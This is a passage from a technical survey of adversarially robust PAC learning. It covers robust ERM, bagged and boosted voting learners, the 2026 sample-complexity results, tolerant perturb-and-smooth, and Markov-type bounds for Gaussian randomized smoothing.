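An improper learner can succeed on these data by taking the majority vote of any three of the hypotheses. The vote returns 1 everywhere, because at most one of them returns 0 at each point. Smoothing a single hypothesis also works, just as it removed the single bad point $s$ in the earlier example. The class is contrived, but it shows that voting helps because the hypotheses have their bad points in different places.

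RERM does work if no perturbation set has more than $K$ points, because the patterns of robust errors then have VC dimension at most of order $v\log K$, according to a lemma by Attias and colleagues that *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* quotes. But if an adversary may raise or lower each of the $d$ values in a digital image by one step, or leave it alone, then $K = 3^d$ and $\log K$ is proportional to $d$, which is 150,528 for the ImageNet pictures discussed above. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of $\log K$. They left open whether any neural network design used in practice has such a gap between proper and improper learning.

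### The boosting learner of 2019

The same 2019 paper also proves that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets, if the learner may be improper. The bound depends on both the VC dimension $v$ and the dual VC dimension $v^*$, which exchanges the roles of inputs and hypotheses. Each input $x$ gives a hypothesis $h$ the label $h(x)$, and $v^*$ is the size of the largest set of hypotheses that the inputs can label in every possible way. It is always less than $2^{v+1}$. For linear classifiers it is about the same as $v$, but some classes reach $2^{v+1} - 1$, which for $v = 10$ is 2,047.

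The learner first runs RERM on every subset of the training set whose size is proportional to $v$, and pools the resulting hypotheses. It then adds every perturbation of every training example to the data. There may be infinitely many, but two perturbations are interchangeable if no hypothesis in the pool is right on one and wrong on the other, so one from each group is enough. The learner then uses boosting, which adds hypotheses one at a time and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong, until at least five ninths of the chosen hypotheses are correct at each perturbation of each training example. Finally, it reduces these hypotheses to a number of order $v^*$, which is enough to keep the majority correct at all of those points.

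The proof that this vote works on new examples relies on how few training examples determine it. There are order $v^*$ voters, each trained on order $v$ examples, so some $k$ examples, with $k$ of order $v v^*$, fix the whole classifier. Suppose $k$ given examples determine a classifier with robust error above $\varepsilon$. The probability that it nevertheless makes no robust error on the other $m - k$ examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$. There are at most $m^k$ ways to choose the $k$ examples, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the robust error is at most

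$$\frac{k\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

Solving for $m$ gives a sample complexity in the realizable setting of

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{v v^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{v v^*}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The agnostic bound has $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and more logarithms. For linear classifiers, the product $v v^*$ is about $v^2$. For the worst classes with $v = 10$, the product is 20,470, about two thousand times what ordinary learning needs. This ratio doubles each time $v$ grows by one.

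This learner is too slow to run because it calls RERM about $m^v$ times, which is $10^{40}$ for 10,000 examples and $v = 10$. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the number of examples could be linear in $v$, a question that took seven years to answer, and suggested looking at "bagging or other ensemble methods".

### A vote over bootstrap samples

Montasser gave the first answer, for the realizable setting, in August 2026, and the learner is indeed a form of bagging. To train one voter, pick a number $t$ at random between $m/4$ and $m-1$, draw $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ training examples, and run RERM on them. Such a random draw is known as a bootstrap sample. After training order $v^* + \log(1/\delta)$ voters in this way, return their majority vote. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its robust error is at most a constant times $(v + \log(1/\delta))/m$. The sample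 complexity is therefore of order

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

exactly as in ordinary learning. The dual dimension now affects only the number of voters.

A vote succeeds where a single RERM fails because the adversary has to fool many voters with the same point. Against one RERM, it can look up that hypothesis's own bad points. Against the vote, it needs a point in $U(x)$ that at least half of the voters mislabel. Write $\hat h_S$ for the RERM trained on a sample $S$ of $m$ examples, and let

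$$a(x,y) = \sup_{z \in U(x)} \Pr_S\big[\hat h_S(z) \ne y\big]$$

be the largest share of all possible RERMs that any one perturbation can fool.

Suppose first that the adversary follows a fixed rule, replacing $x$ by a point $\phi(x)$ in $U(x)$ regardless of how training turned out. Each RERM labels $\phi(x)$ correctly for all of its own training examples, and the VC dimension of the errors at the points $\phi(x)$ is at most $v$. By ordinary learning theory, the average error at $\phi(x)$ on new examples is then at most of order $v/m$, up to a logarithmic factor. Now let $\phi(x)$ be the point that the largest share of RERMs misclassify. This rule is also fixed, because that share is an average over all training sets and does not depend on any single one. So $a(x,y)$ is small for most examples. To avoid the logarithmic factor, Montasser bounds the average of $a^2$ by a constant times $v/m$.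 The share of examples on which some perturbation makes at least half of the RERMs err is then at most four times that bound.

The same argument breaks down for a single RERM, where the best perturbation changes with the training set and no fixed rule describes it.

A learner has only one training set and cannot sample from all possible ones, so it uses bootstrap samples instead. A bootstrap sample of $m-1$ draws from $m$ examples misses any given example with probability at least $1/e$, or about 37%. Each training example can therefore serve as a new example for a good share of the voters, which is enough for the bound to carry over.

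### At most 60v mistakes: the counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate in September 2026, with a different vote and a proof that uses almost no probability theory. They keep each training example with probability 1/2, run RERM on the resulting subset $A$ to get $h_A$, and take a vote in which each of the $2^m$ possible subsets counts once.

The proof counts leave-one-out mistakes. A mistake occurs on example $i$ when the vote over all subsets of the other training examples makes a robust error on $i$. In the realizable setting, the number of mistakes $q$ is at most $60v$, however many training examples there are.

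For each of these $q$ examples, we fix a witness, which is a point $z_i$ in $U(x_i)$ that the vote without example $i$ mislabels. The rest of the proof concerns only these $q$ points.

Many subsets must be wrong at many witnesses. Half of all subsets omit example $i$, and at least half of those give a hypothesis that is wrong at $z_i$, since otherwise the vote would have been right. So at least a quarter of all subsets are wrong at any given witness, and the average subset is wrong at $q/4$ witnesses or more. No subset can be wrong at more than $q$. If a share $s$ of the subsets are wrong at $q/5$ or more witnesses, then

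$$\frac q4 \le s\,q + (1-s)\,\frac q5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge \frac1{16}.$$

These subsets cannot all be wrong in different ways. Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, says that a class can label $q$ points in at most $(eq/v)^v$ ways when $q \ge v \ge 1$. That is far fewer than $2^q$ once $q$ is much larger than $v$. Each labelling of the witnesses corresponds to one pattern of errors. Some single pattern, with at least $q/5$ errors in it, must therefore come from at least

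$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/v)^v}$$

different subsets.

But a pattern with many errors cannot come from many subsets. If a subset contains example $i$, RERM must label all of $U(x_i)$ correctly, and $z_i$ is in $U(x_i)$. A hypothesis that is wrong at $z_i$ can therefore only come from a subset that omits example $i$. All subsets that lead to our pattern omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and there are at most $2^{m - q/5}$ such subsets. Combining the two counts gives

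$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially. At $q = 60v$ with $v = 1$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for all larger $q$ and $v$, which proves the bound.

Because the training examples are independent draws from $D$, $q/m$ is on average the robust error of a vote trained on $m-1$ examples, so the expected robust error is at most $60v/m$. For a class with $v = 100$ and a target of 1%, this means 600,000 examples. That is a lot, but one could imagine collecting that many, unlike the number required by the bound of Mathiasen and colleagues. To get a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ instead of on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one such vote on the first $m/4$ examples, another on the first $m/4+1$, and so on up to the first $m-1$,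 then take a majority vote over the results. The resulting bound has a larger constant, which they leave unspecified.

The proof uses only one fact about the perturbation sets, that $z_i$ belongs to $U(x_i)$. The sets could be balls in any norm and any dimension, or have no geometry at all, which is why $d$ does not appear in the result. The order of the steps also matters, because the vote without example $i$ is a single classifier, so one witness per example serves for all subsets. If each $h_A$ had its own witnesses, Sauer's lemma would no longer apply, and the number of patterns could grow very large, as it does in the class with the private bad points.

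### When no hypothesis is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM is no longer guaranteed to be correct on the examples it trains on, but it makes no more robust errors on them in total than the best hypothesis does. A coin toss decides whether each example is kept for training or omitted. For a class of VC dimension $v$, the number of errors at $m$ fixed witnesses differs between the kept and omitted halves by at most order $\sqrt{vm}$ on average. The excess error on omitted examples is therefore of order $\sqrt{v/m}$ per example, which falls below $\varepsilon$ when $m$ is of order $v/\varepsilon^2$.

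A plain majority vote can err whenever half of the subsets are wrong, so its error rate may be twice the average share of wrong subsets. If the best hypothesis has a robust error of 10%, the guarantee would be 20% plus a small excess, and more data would not lower it to 10%. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of subsets that vote for label 1 and learn the cut-off from the last third of the training data. The robust error averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1 equals the average share of wrong votes at the worst perturbation, so at least one cut-off has a robust error no higher than that share. Finding a good cut-off is as easy as learning a threshold on a line.

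With some further care, this gives the full result. If $R_U^*$ is the robust error of the best hypothesis in the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_U(\hat h) \le R_U^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R_U^*\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

This is the optimal formula for ordinary learning, with robust errors replacing ordinary ones. No learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor for all perturbation sets, because in one case the adversary can't change the input at all, and the problem is then ordinary learning. Montasser also obtains an agnostic result by boosting the realizable learner, but it is weaker by logarithmic factors.

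| Learner | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | RERM calls, realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, boosting | $v v^*/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms | $v v^*/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms | order $m^v$ |
| Montasser, bootstrap samples | $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | $v/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms | order $v^*+\log(1/\delta)$ |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, all subsets | $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ | up to $2^m$; order $v^*+\log(m/\delta)$ per stretch of data if one samples the subsets |

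Both 2026 papers disclose help from AI models. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex on several ideas and proofs.

The projection number of a class determines when a proper learner can do nearly as well. It is the smallest whole number $k \ge 2$ such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in the class, some hypothesis in the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than $1/k$ of them dissent. For thresholds on a line it is 2, because the majority vote of thresholds is a threshold. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a class with a finite projection number $k$ has a proper robust learner that needs on the order of $(v k\log k + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. The class that no proper learner can learn robustly therefore has no finite projection number.

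### Fewer than v* calls are not enough

In ordinary learning, a majority vote over three runs of empirical risk minimization gives an optimal learner. Montasser proved that no constant number of RERM calls is enough for robust learning in general. For every $v$ and every number of examples $m$, there are classes with $v^* = 2^{v+1}-1$ on which a learner that calls RERM at most $v^*-1$ times can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds however the learner combines the returned hypotheses, provided it accesses the class only through RERM.

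The case $v = 1$ shows the idea. Here $v^* = 3$, so the learner gets two hypotheses, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Montasser's class has so many members that fit the training data that neither is likely to be the target, the one with zero robust error. Whichever two RERM returns, there is a pair of points with these labels:

| | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| every other hypothesis, including the target | 1 | 0 |

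The adversary can use the first point when the true label is 1 and the second when it is 0. The learner should label them 1 and 0, but it cannot tell from $f_1$ and $f_2$ which point is which. The training data do not help either, because the input space consists of a huge number of separately shuffled copies of this arrangement, and a new example almost always comes from a copy with no training examples. The learner can therefore only guess. A third hypothesis would let it tell the points apart, and the majority vote of all three would be correct at both points.

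For larger $v$, the class contains such a pair for any $2^{v+1}-2$ returned hypotheses. More training data cannot make up for too few runs of RERM. The effect depends on the class. At $v = 10$, the worst case requires at least 2,047 runs, while for linear classifiers $v^*$ is about $v$. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, unlike those of the boosting learner.

For neural networks, even one exact run of RERM is infeasible, and adversarial training only approximates it. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that longer adversarial training can reduce the robust error on the training set while increasing it on new data. They leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce this overfitting.

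### What the benchmark means for smoothing

Before 2026, smoothing had a statistical argument in its favour. The best bounds for robust learning could be exponential in $v$. By allowing some tolerance, that is, by testing the learner at radius $r$ but comparing it with the best hypothesis at radius $(1+\gamma)r$, researchers had got the dependence on $v$ down to almost linear, and their learners use smoothing. The best such bound, as Montasser reports it, is of order

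$$\frac{v\,\big(\log v + d\log(1+1/\gamma)\big) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

up to further logarithms. For an ImageNet picture and $\gamma = 1$, the term $d\log(1+1/\gamma)$ is about 100,000.

The new bounds contain neither $d$ nor $\gamma$. They also cover tolerant learning, because the best hypothesis at the larger radius has at least as many robust errors as the best one at radius $r$, so a learner that competes with the best at radius $r$ also competes with the best at the larger radius. Even with tolerance, the worst case still needs order $v/\varepsilon$ examples, which is the ordinary rate. This happens when $v$ balls are very far apart and the class contains every way of giving each ball a single label, since enlarging the radius then changes nothing. Relaxing the benchmark radius therefore no longer reduces the number of examples needed in the worst case.

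Tolerance may still allow a simpler algorithm. The learner in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* calls RERM once and then smooths the result, whereas without tolerance one call is not enough in general. The same paper proves that proper learners can fail even with tolerance, so some improper step is still necessary.

These theorems are worst-case over both distributions and perturbation sets. They compare the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest one for ordinary learning, so robustness can still require many extra examples on a particular distribution, as it does in a Gaussian data model by Schmidt and colleagues. The bounds also hold for the worst perturbation sets, and learning with particular sets may take far fewer examples than a bound based on $v$. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give the extreme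 case of a class that contains every possible classifier and an adversary who can move any input anywhere. The VC dimension is infinite, yet only a constant classifier can be robust, and one example reveals which constant. In a more natural case, the hypotheses are linear classifiers with infinitely many features, and the adversary controls all but $d$ of the features. Order $d$ examples are enough, since the learner can ignore the features that the adversary controls. The paper also defines a dimension that depends on both the class and the perturbation sets and determines the realizable sample complexity up to logarithms. Montasser's 2026 result implies that this dimension is at most a constant times $v$.

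Smoothing might do better than bagging in cases like these. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it has access to the perturbation sets of its training examples but no others. RERM is local, and so is any vote over RERMs. Randomized smoothing is not, because it also uses the geometry around the test input. To see how this can matter, suppose there is an infinite row of point pairs, each with an upper point labelled 1, a lower point labelled 0 and a third point in between. Every hypothesis labels the pairs correctly, but the class allows any labelling of the middle points. In each pair, the adversary can move only one of the two points to the middle, and which one varies from pair to pair. A learner with access to all the perturbation sets can label every middle point correctly without any training data. A local learner has to guess for every pair it has not seen, and for any number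 of examples there are perturbation sets that leave it with an expected robust error of at least 1/6. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the example does not contradict the 2026 theorems, but it does show that a method that uses the perturbation sets at test time could, for some classes, need fewer examples than any vote over RERMs.

The bagged vote, in which many classifiers label one input, never comes with a certificate. The smoothed vote can change only gradually as the input moves, but the bagged vote can switch all at once. For example, if a thousand voters are thresholds that all lie between 0.99 and 1, they all choose label 1 at the input 1 and label 0 at 0.98. A user who sees only the unanimous vote at 1 cannot tell how close the switch is.

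One can always smooth the bagged vote, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier. Each noise draw then requires running every voter, so certifying one image with 2,047 voters and 100,000 noise draws would take about 205 million runs.

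## Training on perturbed data and then smoothing

Training a single base classifier on noisy data by an ordinary method and then smoothing it takes far less computation than certifying a vote of thousands of classifiers. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks this way, adding noise to the training images with the same $\sigma$ as in the vote. They did this because, in high dimension, a noisy copy almost never lands near the original image, so clean training images contain almost nothing like the inputs the network classifies in the vote.

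Training on randomly perturbed data is older than randomized smoothing, and Ashtiani and colleagues trace it to handwriting recognition in 1996. They also gave what they believe is the first PAC guarantee for any method that perturbs the training data or smooths the output. The number of examples in their guarantee grows linearly with $v$, as in ordinary learning, but exponentially with the input dimension.

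### A benchmark at a slightly larger radius

The guarantee compares the learner with a weaker benchmark than usual. Write $R_r(h)$ for the robust error of $h$ when the adversary can move an input by at most $r$. A learner with tolerance $\gamma > 0$ knows $r$ and $\gamma$, receives $m$ examples and must satisfy, for every distribution,

$$\Pr\Big[R_r(\hat h) \le \inf_{h\in H} R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h) + \varepsilon\Big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

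With $r = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the learner faces an adversary who can move inputs by 0.5 but only has to match the error of the best hypothesis against an adversary who can move them by 0.55. The number of examples may depend on $\gamma$ but not on $r$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary robust learning. The data are *tolerantly realizable* if some hypothesis has zero robust error at the larger radius, in which case any two inputs with different labels lie more than $2(1+\gamma)r$ apart.

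Ashtiani and colleagues defend this relaxation by pointing out that nobody knows exactly how much an image can change before its label should change too. Someone who chooses $r = 0.5$ would probably have accepted 0.55, so there is little point in competing to arbitrary precision at exactly 0.5.

The argument is weaker when many inputs lie just beyond the radius. For example, if half the data is at $-0.52$ with label 0 and half is at $0.52$ with label 1, a threshold at 0 has zero robust error at radius 0.5. At radius 0.55, every threshold fails on at least one of the two points, so the benchmark is 50% and a classifier that always returns 1 meets the definition.

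### The algorithm

Ashtiani and colleagues call their learner TPaS, for "tolerant perturb and smooth". It replaces each training input $x_i$ with one random point from the ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$ around $x_i$ and keeps the label $y_i$. It then runs any ordinary learner, such as empirical risk minimization, once on the $m$ perturbed examples to produce a base classifier $h$. At a new input $x$, it returns the label that $h$ gives to most of the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $x$.

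For $r = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the training noise extends to distance 1, and the vote covers a ball of radius 0.5. Practitioners usually use the same noise for training and voting, but Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, got better results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when they allowed the two noise levels to differ.

TPaS trains without an adversary. It draws one point from a perturbation set, whereas RERM has to check every point in the set. If an efficient ordinary learner exists for the realizable setting, TPaS also trains efficiently.

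### From average noise error to robust error

The proof has three steps, and the last two also apply, with a different threshold, to other kinds of noise.

The first step treats the perturbed data as an ordinary learning problem. Each perturbed example is an independent draw from a two-stage distribution, which picks $(x,y)$ from $D$ and then a random point $z$ in the large ball around $x$. A hypothesis with zero robust error at radius $(1+\gamma)r$ labels all of these points correctly, so the new problem is realizable. Let

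$$q(x) = \Pr_{z}\big[h(z) \ne y\big]$$

be the noise error at $x$ over the large ball. By the standard realizable bound, an optimal ordinary learner achieves an average noise error $\mathbb E[q(x)] \le \varepsilon_0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$m = C\,\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_0}$$

examples, where $C$ is a constant.

The second step is the argument about nested balls from the end of the section on certificates. By that argument, if

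$$q(x) \le \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac13\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)^{d},$$

then $h$ errs on at most a third of every small ball within the adversary's reach, and the vote is correct at every such point. Any share below one half would do for an exact vote. The stricter limit makes it easy to estimate the vote from random draws: when two thirds of a ball have the right label, the majority of 125 draws is right with probability at least 99.9%.

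The third step is Markov's inequality, which limits how many inputs can have a large noise error when the average is small. If a share $s$ of the inputs have $q(x) > \lambda$, those inputs alone contribute at least $s\lambda$ to the average, so $s \le \varepsilon_0/\lambda$. On all other inputs the vote is correct throughout the ball of radius $r$. The robust error of the smoothed classifier is therefore at most $\varepsilon_0/\lambda$. To bring this down to $\varepsilon$, the ordinary learner must reach $\varepsilon_0 = \lambda\varepsilon$, which takes

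$$m = 3C\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^{d}\,\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove this for general metric spaces, so the distance between two images can also be, for instance, the distance between the features that a network computes from them. Here $d$ is the doubling dimension, meaning that any ball can be covered by $2^d$ balls of half its radius, and the exponent becomes a constant times $d$. In Euclidean space that constant is 1 and $d$ is the number of coordinates.

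### How large the factor is

The base classifier's average noise error must be $3(1+1/\gamma)^d$ times smaller than the target $\varepsilon$, and the number of examples grows by the same factor.

| Tolerance $\gamma$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 10$ | $d = 784$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 363 | $7.8\cdot10^{10}$ | about $10^{817}$ |
| 1 | 12 | 3,072 | $3\cdot10^{236}$ |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.8 | $8\cdot10^{32}$ |
| 100 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 7,300 |

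With $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 10$, a robust error of 1% requires a base classifier that mislabels at most about three noisy copies in a million. Linear classifiers in ten dimensions have $v = 11$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ and ignoring constant factors, ordinary learning needs about 1,400 examples and TPaS needs about 4.3 million.

The last column is for images of handwritten digits, which have 28 by 28 pixels. With $\gamma = 1$, the factor is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around $10^{80}$). Ashtiani and colleagues write that the method is unusable for high-dimensional Euclidean data.

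A huge tolerance makes the factor manageable but requires too much separation between classes. With $\gamma = 100$, some hypothesis must be right everywhere within $101r$ of nearly every image, so images with different labels must lie more than $202r$ apart. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the greatest distance between two images is 28, between an all-black and an all-white one. Even if the two classes were that far apart, $r$ would have to be below 0.14.

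A better proof cannot remove the exponential factor, at least if the ordinary learner may be any method that fits the data. Let all the data sit at a single point $x$ with label 1, and let the class contain two hypotheses. One returns 1 everywhere. The other returns 0 on a ball $B$ of radius $\gamma r$ whose centre lies at distance $r$ from $x$, and 1 elsewhere. Until a perturbed training point lands in $B$, both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, and the learner may return the wrong one. If it does, the adversary can move $x$ to the centre of $B$, where the vote for 0 is unanimous, so the robust error is 1. For $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 10$, $B$ takes up 1/1,024 of the large ball's volume, and 700 perturbed points all miss it with probability about one half.

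RERM at the larger radius rejects the wrong hypothesis after one example, because it checks the whole ball around that example. Drawing thousands of perturbed copies of the same training point would also expose the error, with no new labels. The proof does not cover this variant, because copies of one point are not independent examples.

The paper that introduced TPaS also presents a learner based on compressing the training set, with a bound that grows only linearly with $d$. The 2026 bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri depend on neither $d$ nor $\gamma$, so the remaining advantage of TPaS is that it needs only one run of an ordinary learner.

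### Why the method needs tolerance

Without tolerance, perturb-and-smooth can fail no matter how much data there is. Ashtiani and colleagues show this with two points on a line. Half the data lie at $-1$ and have label 1, and the other half lie at $1$ and have label 0. The adversary can move an input by any distance less than 1. The hypotheses are thresholds that return 1 below some value $t$ and 0 above it.

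The threshold $t = 0$ has zero robust error, and every other threshold has a robust error of at least one half. With $t = 0.001$, for example, the adversary can move the input $1$ to $0.0005$, which the classifier labels incorrectly.

Without tolerance, the training noise has the same radius as the adversary's moves. The perturbed points with label 1 spread evenly between $-2$ and 0, and those with label 0 between 0 and 2. An ordinary learner puts its threshold somewhere in the gap between the two groups, but the data don't determine where 0 lies within that gap. With 1,000 examples, the nearest point on each side is typically about 0.004 from 0. A nonzero threshold within that distance mislabels at most 0.1% of the perturbed points, but its robust error is still one half. More data narrows the gap but never closes it, so a learner with no built-in preference for 0 has probability zero of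 choosing the right threshold.

Smoothing cannot repair a misplaced threshold, because a vote over an interval, like one over Gaussian noise, leaves a linear classifier's labels unchanged.

A tolerance of 0.1 makes the problem easy. The training noise stays at radius 1, but the adversary can move inputs by only $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, so any threshold within 0.09 of 0 has zero robust error. The learner is sure to find such a threshold once a perturbed point has landed within 0.09 of 0 on each side, and 161 examples are enough for this to happen with probability 95%. RERM needs only one example of each label to find $t = 0$, even without tolerance.

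### The same step with Gaussian noise

Markov's inequality also bounds the certified error of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier in terms of its average error under noise. The derivation below follows directly from the certificate of Cohen and colleagues and is not a published theorem.

Let $q(x)$ now be the noise error under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With two labels, the largest noise error that a certificate of radius $r$ allows is $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$. Using this threshold in place of $\lambda$ gives

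$$\text{certified error at } r = \Pr\big[q(x) > \Phi(-r/\sigma)\big] \le \frac{\mathbb E[q(x)]}{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}.$$

The divisor no longer depends on the input dimension. At $r = \sigma$ it is 0.159, so the average noise error has to be 6.3 times smaller than the target, whether the input has ten coordinates or 784. For TPaS with $\gamma = 1$, the factor was 3,072 for ten coordinates and $3\cdot10^{236}$ for 784.

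The two methods differ because they vote over different regions. In high dimension, the small ball in TPaS is such a tiny part of the large one that errors can fill it completely and still be too rare to affect the average over the large ball. With Gaussian smoothing, the noisy copies of $x'$ come from nearly the same distribution as those of $x$, so errors that are rare around $x$ stay fairly rare around $x'$.

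Uniform noise has the same advantage if training and voting use balls of equal size. For $d = 784$ and balls of radius $28r$, the overlap formula of Yang and colleagues implies that the correct label wins everywhere within distance $r$ of $x$ if the noise error at $x$ is below about 12%. TPaS with the same training noise would vote over balls of radius $27r$, and its lemma would allow an error on only one noisy copy in seven trillion. Voting over the full ball removes the exponential factor and keeps the realizable rate, but only if some hypothesis is correct everywhere within $28r$.

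The Markov step for Gaussian noise closely resembles a published argument. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes an earlier learner by Lange and Vasilyan that competes with linear classifiers. The learner limits the average probability that Gaussian noise changes the label a classifier gives to an input. By Markov's inequality, this probability is below 0.1 for most inputs. These inputs become robust after a correction step that flips the label of any point that disagrees with more than 80% of its noisy copies. The probability measures only stability, because it compares the classifier's label for $x$ with its labels for the noisy copies, whereas $q(x)$ compares the copies' labels with the true label. Bounding the robust error therefore requires adding the ordinary error.

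### Gaussian noise makes the problem agnostic

The Gaussian bound has no exponential factor, but its numerator cannot reach zero. A classifier with zero noise error at one input must return that input's label almost everywhere, so it misclassifies almost every noisy copy of any input that has the other label. If both labels occur in the data, no classifier has zero noise error on all inputs, even when a wide margin separates the two classes in the clean data. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result, that for some distributions a task learnable with zero error before smoothing is not learnable with zero error afterwards.

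The training problem is therefore agnostic. Write

$$\eta = \inf_{h \in H} \mathbb E\big[q_h(x)\big]$$

for the best average noise error in the class, where $q_h$ is the noise error of $h$. An optimal agnostic learner, trained on one noisy copy of each example, comes close to $\eta$. The learner may be improper, because any classifier can serve as the base classifier. If one takes Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound for an adversary who cannot change the input, and divides it by $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

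$$\text{certified error at } r \le \frac{\eta}{\Phi(-r/\sigma)} + \frac{C}{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

More training data shrinks the second term to nothing. The first term does not contain $m$ and remains however large the training set is. To push the second term below $\varepsilon$, one needs on the order of

$$\frac{\eta\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2\,\Phi(-r/\sigma)^2} + \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,\Phi(-r/\sigma)}$$

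examples.

The result now depends on how large $\eta$ is. *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) studies the same quantity in order to find faster learning algorithms. Its learner works with clean inputs and only has to match the error that the best hypothesis makes on noisy ones, a weaker benchmark that makes faster algorithms possible. The paper also bounds $\eta$ in terms of robust error. Suppose each hypothesis depends on the input only through $k$ directions, which may differ between hypotheses. If $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $\rho/\sqrt{k\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, then $\eta$ exceeds the best robust error at radius $\rho$ by no more than $\varepsilon$, because the noise rarely moves an input farther than $\rho$ along a hypothesis's $k$ directions.

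For linear classifiers, $k = 1$, so a noise level somewhat below the margin is enough. If all $d$ directions matter, the noise level must be about $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the margin to meet this condition, which is one reason the noise error can stay high in high dimension.

Even a very simple class can have a large $\eta$. Lange and colleagues give the example of a band between two parallel planes $r/100$ apart, where the true label is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. Gaussian noise on the scale of $r$ moves nearly every noisy copy of an input out of the band, so the vote labels every input 0 and the smoothed classifier gets every input in the band wrong. They conclude that, beyond linear classifiers, smoothing enough to remove an adversary's targets also introduces a lot of error.

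Noise has one statistical benefit that a bound based on $v$ misses. Gao and colleagues proved that when training noise exceeds a critical level, fewer labellings of the training set can be fitted without error, so a learner may need fewer examples to find the best one. In their experiments with randomly labelled data, more noise brought training and test accuracy closer together but considerably reduced accuracy.

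Minimizing the average noise error may also be the wrong goal. Pal and Sulam compared training on noisy and on clean data, assuming that the learner finds the best possible classifier in both cases. For some distributions, noisy training only increases the ordinary error of the smoothed classifier, because the regions with label 1 lie far apart and noise shrinks each of them separately. When the regions are close together, noisy training can help, and their experiments suggest that real images are of this kind. Their theorems cover only ordinary error, not certified error.

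### What 10% certified error requires

The Markov bound guarantees a certified error of at most 10% only if the average noise error is at most $0.1\cdot\Phi(-r/\sigma)$.

| Radius | $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ | Average noise error that guarantees 10% | Bound if the average noise error is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = \sigma$ | 0.159 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| $r = 2\sigma$ | 0.023 | 0.23% | 44% |

With $\eta = 1\%$, $v = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the leftover term at $r = \sigma$ takes up 6.3 of the 10 percentage points allowed. The learner may exceed the best noise error by about 0.6 percentage points, which takes on the order of 47,000 examples, ignoring constants. At $r = 2\sigma$ the leftover term is 44%, so no amount of training data brings the bound down to 10%. Reaching 10% would require a class with a best noise error below 0.23%, or a different $\sigma$. If $\eta$ were half the permitted average at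 each radius, the learner would need about 26,000 examples at $r = \sigma$ and 181,000 at $r = 2\sigma$.

The Markov bound is the best possible bound based on the average noise error alone. For example, if a tenth of the inputs have a noise error just above 15.9% and the rest have none, the average is 1.6% and the certified error at $r = \sigma$ is exactly 10%.

On other data the bound can be far above the true certified error. For example, if half the data is at $-1$ with one label and half is at $1$ with the other, smoothing the threshold at 0 with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives both points a noise error of 2.3%. The bound on the certified error is then 14% at $r = 0.5$ and 100% at $r = 1$, but the true certified error is zero at both radii because both points have a certified radius of exactly 1.

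At $r = 1$, however, this perfect result requires a threshold of exactly 0. A threshold learned from noisy data will miss 0 slightly, which leaves one of the two points with a certified radius just below 1 and makes the certified error one half. At $r = 0.95$, any threshold within 0.05 of 0 certifies both points.

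## Robust training followed by smoothing

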